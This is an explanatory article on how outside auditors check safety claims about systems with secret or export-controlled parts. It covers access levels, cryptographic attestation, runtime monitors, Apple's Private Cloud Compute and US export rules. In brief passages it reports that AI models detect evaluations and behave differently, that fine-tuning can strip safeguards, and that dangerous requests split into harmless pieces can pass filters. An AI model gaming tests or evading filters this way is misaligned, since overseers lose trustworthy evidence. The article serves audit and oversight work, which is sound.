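# Third-party audit of safety claims when components are proprietary or export-controlled

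## What a third-party audit must show, and why some parts stay closed

A third-party audit of a safety claim is a check on whether the claim is true, done by someone independent of the system's maker and its customers. Financial auditors and consumer-product laboratories routinely do comparable work on confidential material, and several AI companies now let outside evaluators test their models before release. An audit is harder when the system has a closed component, a part the auditor cannot receive because the company keeps it secret or a government restricts who can see it. The auditor must then find evidence about that component without having it, and tell readers how much the evidence shows.

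The example drone, an invented product that inspects power lines, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Anyone can read its open-source flight software, but the maker keeps its own AI route planner secret. The navigation unit comes from a supplier, and export law limits who may receive its technical details.

### Claims, parties and evidence

A safety claim is a checkable statement about how a system behaves or how its maker built it, with its conditions and limits. An example is "With software version 3.1, in winds up to 10 metres per second, the drone stays at least 5 metres from a live line." If the maker tells a power company only that the drone is safe, no auditor can check that statement, because it names no behaviour to observe or limit to measure against.

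AI developers can write claims of the same kind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. The example's top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Where nobody can put a number on safety, a developer can instead claim that a system is at least as safe as an earlier version on relevant tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a *marginal safety claim*.

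Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as the claim that the model is safe enough to release. To assess a normative claim, an auditor also needs the developer's reasons for choosing the threshold. According to the paper, developers rarely publish those reasons, and the more that depends on a claim, the harder it is to reproduce.

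The audited company makes a safety claim, the auditor checks it, and the relying party acts on the auditor's finding. The relying party may be a customer, a regulator, an insurer or a foreign government; for the drone it is the power company. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a third party as a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls is doing a first-party check. A purchaser who inspects the goods is doing a second-party check, and so is a regulator acting for consumers.

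ISO/IEC define verification as confirming with objective evidence that something is truthful, and apply the term to events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about future use, they use the weaker term validation, which means confirming that the claim is plausible. By these definitions, an auditor could verify the test results behind RobotCorp's claim but could only validate the claim itself, because the three months have not passed yet.

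Evidence verifies a claim only if it would have been different had the claim been false. The maker's signed assurance is weak evidence, because a maker who was honestly mistaken would sign the same page. Test flights are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on their number and conditions. If the drone flies too close to the line on one flight in 100, a set of 50 test flights will be clean about 60% of the time, and a set of 500 less than 1% of the time. If all 500 take place in still air, they aren't evidence of how the drone flies in wind.

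AI models pose a problem for auditors that drones do not. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concluded that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that detects a test may therefore pass it whether or not the safety claim is true.

### Why publication alone does not close the gap

Companies could in principle avoid this problem by publishing their evidence, but they publish too little of it. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 conference paper by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers and found that a reader could check 21% of them using only what the maker had released alongside each claim. The sample is small and the scoring scheme is Chaudhury's own. The causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to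 the setting in which the maker ran the evaluation. A company could fix the wording and fill in much of the missing procedure without revealing secrets.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of public disclosure will let outsiders judge many details relevant to safety, because those details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some would also help an attacker break the safeguards they describe. The paper adds that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. It proposes frontier AI auditing, which it defines as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, by auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier"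 covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The paper grades these audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a middle course between publishing evidence and withholding it, which they call controlled disclosure. A confidential panel or an approved independent auditor sees the material, and the public gets a summary with the reasons for each redaction. Under their proposal, if even a confidential reviewer cannot see the material, the company may state the claim as background but not use it to justify a release.

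### Four reasons for closure

A part may stay closed because of trade secrecy, a supplier's licence terms, export law or classified status. In each case the auditor asks for a file and does not get it, but the reason determines who can authorise its release.

The owner of a trade secret chooses whether to disclose it. The drone's maker keeps the route planner closed because a rival could copy it, but could show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. AI developers also withhold material because they fear misuse, such as details of how they think someone might use a model to build a biological weapon. Preventing misuse is a weightier reason for secrecy than commercial advantage, but the developer still usually decides what to disclose.

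Licence terms bind a company that uses a part without owning it. If the drone's maker bought the navigation unit under a contract that forbids sharing its firmware, the maker needs the supplier's permission to show the firmware to the auditor, unless the contract has an exception for audits.

Export law requires a company to get a government licence before it transfers certain goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign persons. The rule can apply within a single office, since export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information, as Brundage and colleagues note. Even if the maker and the supplier are willing to give an auditor access, the auditor may have to wait for a licence.

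A government classifies information when it decides that disclosure would harm national security, and only people it has cleared may see it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects third-party assessors to be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where an assessor may hold a clearance that the developer's staff lack.

The owner can waive trade secrecy and sometimes the licence terms, but only a government can lift the other two restrictions. Several restrictions often apply to the same part, and removing one leaves the rest in place. For example, an export licence for the drone's navigation unit would not oblige the supplier to hand anything over. Privacy law can also limit access to some training datasets, regardless of what the company holding them wants.

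In an AI system the closed parts are usually these:

- **Model weights**, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Whoever copies them can run the model, and can also retrain it. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in language models by further training on a small number of harmful examples.
- **Training data**, which may contain personal information, copyrighted work or purchased collections. A published description of the data is no easy substitute: significant technical barriers still stand in the way of checking such descriptions through access to the model, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).
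- **Safeguard classifiers**, smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Developers fear that an attacker who could study them would learn to slip past.
- **Firmware**, the software that a manufacturer builds into a device, and **chip designs**. These normally belong to suppliers, and export law covers some of them. An AI developer may never have received them, in which case it has nothing to show the auditor.

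### Levels of access

Components are seldom completely closed to auditors. An auditor who isn't allowed a copy of the route planner may still be able to run it or interview the engineers who built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the standard account of these levels of access. It borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the system.

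| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on other models | The cause of a failure; the separate effect of each filter |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Use that information to steer attacks | Most of the internals |
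| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Compute the most damaging inputs, study the mechanism, look for dormant abilities | How the developer made and uses the system |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Trace a fault to its origin, aim tests at likely weak points, judge the developer's decisions | The behaviour of the running system |

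Black-box access can show that a failure exists, but its main weakness is that it cannot show that none does without further assumptions, because there are too many possible inputs to try. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that when evaluators test the public version of a product, its guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and caps on queries may leave too few results for sound statistics.

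Casper and colleagues illustrate the gain from white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample answers, but white-box access also lets them check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal activity. If they can't be detected, that is stronger evidence that the model will reliably avoid pandering in this way.

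Outside-the-box access reveals problems that are hard to see in the model's behaviour. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. But an auditor with only documents cannot query the system, so outside-the-box access complements the other levels of access rather than ranking above them.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model's internals but not copy the weights. This removes most of the danger of a leak, which is a large part of the case for keeping auditors out. Developers have other motives for refusing access, since a deep audit may expose poor performance or create legal liability. In 2021 Google, lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, said there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to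 its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, wrote in May 2026 that several companies grant pre-release access voluntarily. A regulator who arrives after an accident typically starts with black-box access too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the external regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator, who can get deeper access only if whoever holds the model cooperates.

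Researchers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access. Both groups use "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, but in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* it means logs and configuration with no view of the internals. If an audit report states only "we had grey-box access", readers can't tell whether the auditor saw any of the internals, so a list of what the auditor received is more useful.

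### Digests, signatures and attestation

Whatever the level of access, the auditor has to know that the file they examined is the one the customer will run. Three cryptographic tools make this possible without showing the file to anyone else.

A digest is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies methods for computing digests. With these methods, any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and it is infeasible to work back from a digest to a file or to find two files with the same digest.

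A toy example shows how the check works. Suppose the route planner's settings file holds four numbers: a speed limit of 12, a planned clearance of 7 metres, a battery reserve of 30% and a pause of 5 seconds after a lost signal. The auditor multiplies each number by its position in the list, adds the results and keeps the last two digits as the digest. The sum is 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, so the auditor writes 36 in the report. If someone later cuts the clearance to 2 metres, the sum falls to 126 and the digest becomes 26, so the power company can see that this is not the file the auditor examined. This toy digest is easy to forge, because also raising the speed limit to 22 brings the sum back to 136. NIST's methods are designed to make such forgery infeasible, and the widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits instead of two digits.

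A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for a digest. The maker keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the digest. If someone swaps the file, the digest changes and the check fails. Auditors can also sign, which ties their findings to one exact version. A valid signature is not evidence that the file is safe.

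Attestation extends the idea to software running on a machine outside the auditor's control. The hardware measures the software, typically by computing its digest, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has arranged for it to hold. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares one form of the process to a passport. A citizen shows documents to the passport office once, and border officers then accept the passport without seeing those documents. Similarly, a verifier compares the signed digest with a list of approved ones, and the relying party accepts the verifier's result. The power company could thus confirm that its drone runs the planner the auditor examined, without seeing the planner itself. It would still be trusting the hardware's manufacturer,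 and the attestation would identify the software without showing that it is safe.

To audit the drone, the auditor first divides it into parts they can inspect and parts they cannot, then finds out who may lawfully see each closed part. Next, the auditor secures access by contract, by voluntary agreement or under a law that compels it. There are five ways to get evidence about the parts that remain closed: testing them from outside, inspecting them under supervision, relying on a reviewer who is allowed to look, running the audit inside protected hardware, and proving a result by cryptography or recomputation. Finally, the auditor writes an opinion that names the parts they did not examine.

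## Dividing the system into parts that can be inspected and parts that cannot

An auditor can read the drone's flight software but not its route planner, so a claim about the whole drone rests on two different kinds of evidence. Before collecting any of it, the auditor lists the parts, marks each one open or closed, and works out which parts the claim depends on. For AI systems, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, list seven components: computing hardware, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational records and controls, and human labour. They argue that each component has its own degree of openness, and they criticise policymakers for treating a model's openness as a single feature. They read the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan as more or less equating "open source" with published weights.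 An auditor who relied on that label would not learn whether the training data was also open.

### Open core and what a maker can publish

An open-core design has a base that anyone can inspect and some closed additions. The pattern comes from commercial software, where companies give away a basic product and charge for additions. Nobel and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the education company Instructure, which releases one version of its software under an open licence and keeps a proprietary version with extra features. In the example drone, the flight software is the open core, and the route planner and navigation unit are the closed additions.

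The most important question for an audit is whether the safety functions are in the open or closed part of the system. If the closed planner alone keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace, reading the flight software gives no evidence that the drone will stay out, but if the flight software checks every route before the drone follows it, the auditor can examine that check. A maker who wants a convincing audit can therefore put the safety checks in the open core and keep the commercially valuable parts closed. The licence also matters, because some licences let anyone read the code but not modify it, and an auditor may want to insert faults to test how the code handles them.

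The maker can publish a good deal about a closed part without opening it. An interface specification lists the part's inputs and outputs. A route planner, for example, takes in a position, a wind reading and a map, and produces a list of waypoints. From this, an outsider knows what to feed the planner and what to measure, but not how it chooses a route. Test tools, such as a flight simulator loaded with the maker's scenarios, let outsiders repeat the maker's tests and add their own. A public release log shows which versions the maker has shipped, and a laboratory's signed test result identifies the version tested by its digest.

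A build recipe gives the exact tools and steps that turn source code into a program. It is most useful for the open parts. If the build is reproducible, anyone who follows the recipe gets an identical program with an identical digest, and can confirm that the drone runs the code the maker published. Without this check, a maker could publish clean source code and ship something else. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that the quality of such measures varies significantly among vendors, and cites Intel's software modules for protected hardware as an example with extensive documentation and reproducible builds.

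Publishing a program's digest is less useful to outsiders when the program is closed. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that an outsider can compute the digest independently if the source is open and the build reproducible, or if the maker releases the finished program. If the maker releases neither, the outsider can confirm only that a program with that digest is running, and has to trust the maker about what it does. Imamura proposes linking the digest to the results of an audit run inside protected hardware.

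A digest can also reveal the contents of a small file. The drone's settings file holds four numbers, and a rival who knows roughly what range each one falls in may have only 3.6 million combinations to try. A laptop could compute the digest of every combination in seconds and see which one matched. The maker can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the digest and giving that number only to the auditor.

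### Contracts for each part

Suppose the drone's maker claims that the drone enters a no-fly zone on at most 1 flight in 10,000. The navigation unit, the planner and the flight software all affect whether that is true, so the auditor and the maker divide the claim by writing a contract for each part. These contracts are engineering specifications and need not be legal agreements. Each one states how the part will behave (its guarantee) if its inputs and surroundings meet certain conditions (its assumptions). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses such contracts for control systems with many parts, so that the components' guarantees together imply the property the whole system must keep.

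| Part | Can the auditor read it? | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation unit | No | Clear view of the sky; no radio interference | The reported position is within 3 metres of the true one |
| Route planner | No | Position within 3 metres; current map of zones | It heads for a no-fly zone on at most 1 flight in 100 |
| Monitor in the flight software | Yes | Position within 3 metres; current map; wind up to 10 metres per second | It fails to stop at most 1 in 100 of the flights that head for a zone |

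The auditor can find some faults by comparing the rows. The navigation unit's guarantee of 3 metres covers what the planner and the monitor assume. If the planner's contract had assumed 1 metre instead, the auditor would have found a gap without opening either part. The auditor should also ask what happens beside a steel tower, which blocks part of the sky. The navigation unit's guarantee does not hold there, and a drone that inspects power lines spends much of its time near towers.

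The auditor then reads the monitor's source code and checks it against its contract. The contracts for the planner and the navigation unit are safety claims, and the auditor still needs evidence for them. Dividing the claim reduces the number of trials needed, since it takes about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100 and about 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000. It also reduces what the owner of a closed part has to disclose. The supplier of the navigation unit has to support the 3-metre figure but does not have to explain how the unit corrects its signal.

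### Runtime assurance

The monitor in the table is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, inspectable mechanism watches a complicated one while it operates and takes over before it can do harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple safe controller can handle dangerous situations but performs less well. A safety monitor decides which controller is in charge. In the drone, the closed planner is the high-performance controller, and the safe controller is a routine in the flight software that brakes and hovers.

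The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to succeed. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes how designers define this point. They define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the safe controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. At its speed limit of 12 metres per second, the drone travels 6 metres in the half-second it needs to react. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 18 metres, and the reported position may be wrong by 3 metres. The monitor therefore has to step in when the reported distance to a no-fly zone falls to 27 metres. The drone may need more than that if a gust pushes it forward or a motor responds late, which is how the monitor can fail on 1 in 100 of the flights it should stop.

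With this design, an auditor no longer has to rely mainly on evidence from the closed part. The monitor and the braking routine might be a few hundred lines of code, which one person can read in a way that nobody can read a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the idea to aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

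Even the backup controller can be closed to the auditor. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation, and proved that the design is safe. Before accepting a command, the monitor calculates where the command would lead and whether a safe plan would still be available from there. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The method uses no information about the inside of either controller, so the auditor could check the monitor without inspecting them. The auditor would still have to trust the monitor's prediction of how the aircraft moves and its data on the aircraft's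 position.

*Certified Control* requires that the rest of the system be unable to interfere with any such monitor and that the monitor's check be sufficient to ensure safety. *S3A* (2012), which uses Simplex to protect against malicious software, addresses interference by putting the monitor and the safe controller on a separate chip from the complex controller. Whether the check is sufficient depends on the application, and designers have to work out the switching rule separately for each one.

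*S3A* also points out that Simplex lets engineers upgrade the complex controller safely, which helps when a supplier updates a closed part every few weeks. The drone's safety claim benefits less because its monitor is not perfect. If a new version of the planner headed for a no-fly zone on 2 flights in 100 instead of 1, the drone would enter zones twice as often, even with the same monitor. The auditor's opinion therefore has to name the versions of both the planner and the monitor.

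### Software independence

Runtime assurance prevents a bad outcome, while an approach from research on voting machines makes sure that somebody can detect one. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, called a voting system software-independent if a hidden fault or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election result. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Rivest (2008) sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

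Rivest contrasts two kinds of voting machine. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records is software-dependent, because if it records a vote wrongly, officials have no other record to compare it with. An optical scanner reads a paper ballot that the voter has filled in. Its software may also be faulty, but officials can count a sample of the ballots by hand and compare the totals. To tell the two kinds apart, Rivest proposes a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary could then change the result without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent.

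The test removes much of an auditor's need to see inside a closed component. The scanner's code could stay secret, and the hand count would be just as informative. Rivest also explains why two more obvious checks are weaker. Confirming that a machine runs its certified software does not show that the software is free of errors. Running test votes on election day does not catch malicious code that can distinguish a test from a real election. Auditors of AI models have the same difficulty when a model behaves differently under evaluation.

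Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election, as they can with a recount of paper ballots. A drone cannot meet this standard, because nobody can undo a flight over an airport. Detecting intrusions is still useful, though. If the drone carries a sealed recorder from another manufacturer, the power company can compare the drone's recorded track with the map of zones and count the intrusions without trusting the planner or the monitor. The company could then check whether the claimed rate held in service, and ground the fleet if it did not.

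### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, or PCC, shows how a company can combine open and closed layers in a working AI service. Apple devices send it requests too demanding for a model on the device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the service uses a person's data only to answer the request, deletes it afterwards, and never makes it available to Apple's staff. The servers have to read a request to answer it, so encryption alone cannot support this claim, and outsiders need evidence about the software on those servers.

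Apple has committed to publishing the finished program files of every production release of its server software, including the operating system. It also enters the digest of each release in a public log, where any deletion can be detected. A user's device checks a server's attestation against the log and refuses to send data if the server's software is not listed. A company that logged one program and ran another would therefore receive no requests from devices that made the check correctly. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the files, so people may use a release before researchers can examine it.

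Researchers can also run a slightly modified PCC release on an ordinary Mac, using the virtual research environment described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can inspect and alter the software, check the log, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

Several layers remain closed. Apple publishes source code only for certain components that matter for security, under a limited-use licence. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that without reproducible builds, researchers cannot confirm that this source code matches the programs in production. They can study the published programs directly, but this is slower than reading source code. The research environment does not give access to the production models, so it is of little use for auditing the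 service's answers rather than its privacy.

Outsiders cannot watch Apple install its servers, so Apple hired an auditor for that layer. The auditor's reports cover the processes for setting up the servers, verifying them and protecting the information inside them. Apple states on the page where it publishes the reports that the auditor expresses no opinion on its AI services. The reports support Apple's privacy claim, but they are not evidence that the AI is safe.

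In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation now relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Other companies' designs are harder to check from outside. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, notes that Google's own Private AI Compute had neither open source code nor a program file available for inspection, and that Anthropic had published only a high-level overview of its approach.

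### An open server with closed weights

AI companies can also divide a system between the model and the software that serves it. This software, called an inference server, loads the model's weights, runs users' requests through the model and returns the answers. The server can be open source while the weights stay proprietary, and different organisations may hold each part. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference distinguishes the model owner, the data supplier and the computing provider, each of which may have information to hide from the others. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator of the machines is trusted to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but must not see the unencrypted weights.

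The AI company Cohere sells a service built this way. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the software images that run in the protected hardware are open source and the build is reproducible, so a customer can check that the server has no means of copying prompts to Cohere. Some low-level firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed. Attestation confirms that the firmware is genuine and identifies its version, but customers have to trust the vendors about what it does.

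How much the open server contributes to an audit depends on the claim. If the claim is that the service does not retain prompts, the auditor can read the code that receives, processes and deletes them, and hardly needs to know anything about the weights. The contract for the weights can be as short as "the file contains only numbers", and the auditor can make the server enforce it by rejecting any file format that can carry executable code. If the claim is that the model refuses to help build a biological weapon, reading the server code will not show whether the refusals occur, because they come from the weights. The open code would help only if it included a filter on the model's answers, and the auditor would still have to test how well the filter recognised dangerous ones.

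### The drone's failure arithmetic

The auditor can combine the numbers in the drone's contracts. Over 100,000 flights, a planner that only just meets its contract heads for a no-fly zone 1,000 times. The monitor misses 1 in 100 of those, so the drone enters a zone 10 times. That is 1 flight in 10,000, exactly the maximum the claim allows.

The calculation relies on the table's assumption that the reported position is right. The planner and the monitor both get their position from the closed navigation unit. Suppose that on 1 flight in 5,000 the unit reports a position far from the true one, perhaps because of radio interference. The planner then steers into a no-fly zone without detecting it, and the monitor, using the same false position, does not step in. This causes 20 intrusions in the 100,000 flights. With the other 10, the total is 30, or about 3 in 10,000, so the claim fails.

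Neither the planner nor the monitor has broken its contract, since both contracts assume the position is accurate to within 3 metres. If the auditor tested each in a laboratory with correct positions, both would pass. Over all flights, however, the monitor now misses about 3 in 100 of the flights it should stop. The figure of 1 in 100 was true only for flights with good navigation, but the multiplication applied it to every flight.

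| Design | Intrusions with good navigation, per 100,000 flights | Intrusions from the shared fault | Total | Claim allows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation never misleads | 10 | 0 | 10 | Met |
| Navigation misleads planner and monitor together | 10 | 20 | 30 | Failed |
| The same, with a monitor that never fails on good data | 0 | 20 | 20 | Failed |
| Separate position source that catches 9 in 10 of the misled flights | 10 | 2 | 12 | Failed |
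| The same, with a monitor that misses 1 in 200 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Met |

The third row shows why it is a mistake to put all the effort into the part the auditor can read. Even a flawless monitor leaves twice as many intrusions as the claim allows, because the fault is in the position source it relies on. A separate position source removes most of this shared fault, but the original design left no margin for the rest, so the maker also needs a better monitor.

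An auditor should list everything that the closed part and its monitor have in common before multiplying their failure rates. This may include position data, the power supply, the clock, the map of zones, the processor and any software library that both use. The interface specifications show much of this without exposing the closed parts. Overlaps inside a closed part are harder to spot, so the auditor should ask the part's owner for a list of the libraries it contains, which reveals far less than the code would.

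A second supplier does not always solve the problem. If the drone carried another satellite receiver from a different company, the same radio interference could mislead both, whereas a camera that recognised landmarks would fail for different reasons. Rivest similarly doubted that running voting systems from several vendors side by side would cure dependence on software. He also gives the easily overlooked example of an election that uses paper ballots but still depends on software because the electronic list of who has voted has no paper copy, so nobody can check that the number of ballots is right. The drone's sealed recorder would have the same weakness if it took its position from the navigation unit, because its track would show a clean flight on the 20 occasions that matter.

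### When safety does not divide

The drone's maker could repair the arithmetic because the auditor found the shared fault and could quantify it. Critics of this division can reply that safety often belongs to the whole system, and that parts can be dangerous together even when each meets its specification. The contracts cover only the interactions that somebody anticipated. PCC had a failure of this sort in 2026. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reported that a researcher using Apple's own test environment had shown that a server with planted files could leak information about requests and still produce the same attestation as a clean one. The attestation correctly identified the installed software, but the privacy claim also depended on files that the attestation did not cover. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records the release in which Apple fixed the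 flaw.

A system can also pass its check while causing harm the check does not cover. Rivest notes that a voting machine might show one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. Every vote would be recorded as cast and every recount would agree, but the machine would have influenced the election. He places this outside software independence, which concerns only whether the result matches the votes. The gap is wider for AI, where a user can ask a model for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking pieces, and a filter that judges each answer separately may pass all ten.

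These cases suggest that contracts are not a complete account of safety, but the division is still useful. An auditor who starts from the harm and works backwards, asking how the drone could end up in a no-fly zone, will reach the navigation unit whether or not the maker's diagram connects it to the monitor. Tests of the assembled system can then expose interactions that the contracts left out. The researcher could find the flaw in PCC because Apple had released the whole server software to run, not just a specification for each part. Contracts also make surprises easier to trace. The drone's contracts allow occasional intrusions, but if the long-run rate is higher than 1 flight in 10,000, then some part broke its guarantee, an assumption was false, or the auditor combined the guarantees wrongly.

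The reply is convincing when the makers can define the harm in terms that a monitor can measure. For example, a no-fly zone has coordinates, and whether a server keeps a copy of a prompt depends on its software and storage. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful conversation, so an auditor cannot derive a claim that the system prevents such conversations from contracts for the weights, the filter and the server. The auditor has to test the complete system as users will encounter it, and if the weights are closed, the whole claim has to be treated as a claim about a closed component.

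## Establishing who may lawfully see each part

Export law and the supplier's contract may bar some members of an audit team from seeing a closed part that others are allowed to see. The auditor therefore works out which members may see each closed part before asking for access.

### What US law counts as an export

Two sets of US export rules apply to most audits. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other defence articles and technical data about them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technical information. The EAR are strictest on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A navigation unit could fall under either set of rules, so the auditor asks the supplier how it is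 classified. A supplier that isn't sure can ask the State Department whether the ITAR apply, or ask BIS for a classification.

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item or file out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A release can happen through conversation, or when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals technology or source code. An engineer who explains the navigation unit's signal processing to a foreign auditor in Texas may therefore have made an export, even without handing over a file.

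A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. An Indian citizen on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not. The EAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR also count every earlier citizenship. A release to an engineer who is a former Chinese citizen and now a Canadian citizen is therefore an export only to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

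Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, recipient and use. Items subject to the EAR but not on BIS's list of controlled items are designated EAR99, and most auditors can receive them without a licence.

The EAR can also apply outside the United States. A foreign-made product is generally subject to the EAR if controlled US components make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive components, any amount is enough. If a foreign audit firm lawfully receives controlled technology, showing it to an employee of a third nationality can count as a reexport. BIS exempts some of these releases to permanent employees, but a specialist hired for one audit may not qualify.

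### What the rules leave out

Published technology and software are outside the EAR if anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. An auditor of any nationality can therefore read the drone's published flight software. Sharing code with ten auditors under a confidentiality agreement is not publication. Encryption code must meet extra conditions. The flight software probably contains encryption code to protect the drone's radio link, so the maker should check that it has met those conditions.

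BIS also excludes some technology that a company releases to develop or apply a published standard. As worded, the exclusion could help an auditor checking a product against such a standard. However, it covers only lightly controlled items and a few special categories, such as certain cryptographic technology, so it probably would not cover the navigation unit's design.

The audit's findings are usually easier to share than the evidence behind them. A reader might learn how to build the unit from a diagram of the filter that corrects its signal, but not from a statement that its position error stayed below 3 metres in 300 trials. The auditor should ask the supplier to check the draft opinion for controlled technology before it goes to a foreign power company.

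### Encryption and the remote session

Burns (2011), a lawyer who blogged about export law, pointed out that when someone sends controlled data over the internet, the administrators of any server along the route could read it, and that a message between two people in the United States might pass through a foreign server.

BIS adopted a rule in 2016 that deals with encrypted data. Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

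- The material is unclassified.
- It is encrypted end to end. It must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a Country Group D:5 country. This is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

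Under the EAR, a person who can access only the encrypted form of the evidence has not received an export, so a US auditor can store encrypted evidence on a cloud provider's servers in Ireland without making one.

The rule does not let a foreign auditor read controlled material in a remote session. Suppose the navigation unit's supplier shows the firmware's source code to an engineer in Brazil over an encrypted connection. The exclusion covers sending, taking and storing the code, but not reading it, and BIS defines release to include visual inspection that reveals source code. The supplier also cannot send an encrypted archive and email the password later, because passing on a password needs the same authorisation as the material itself if the sender knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release.

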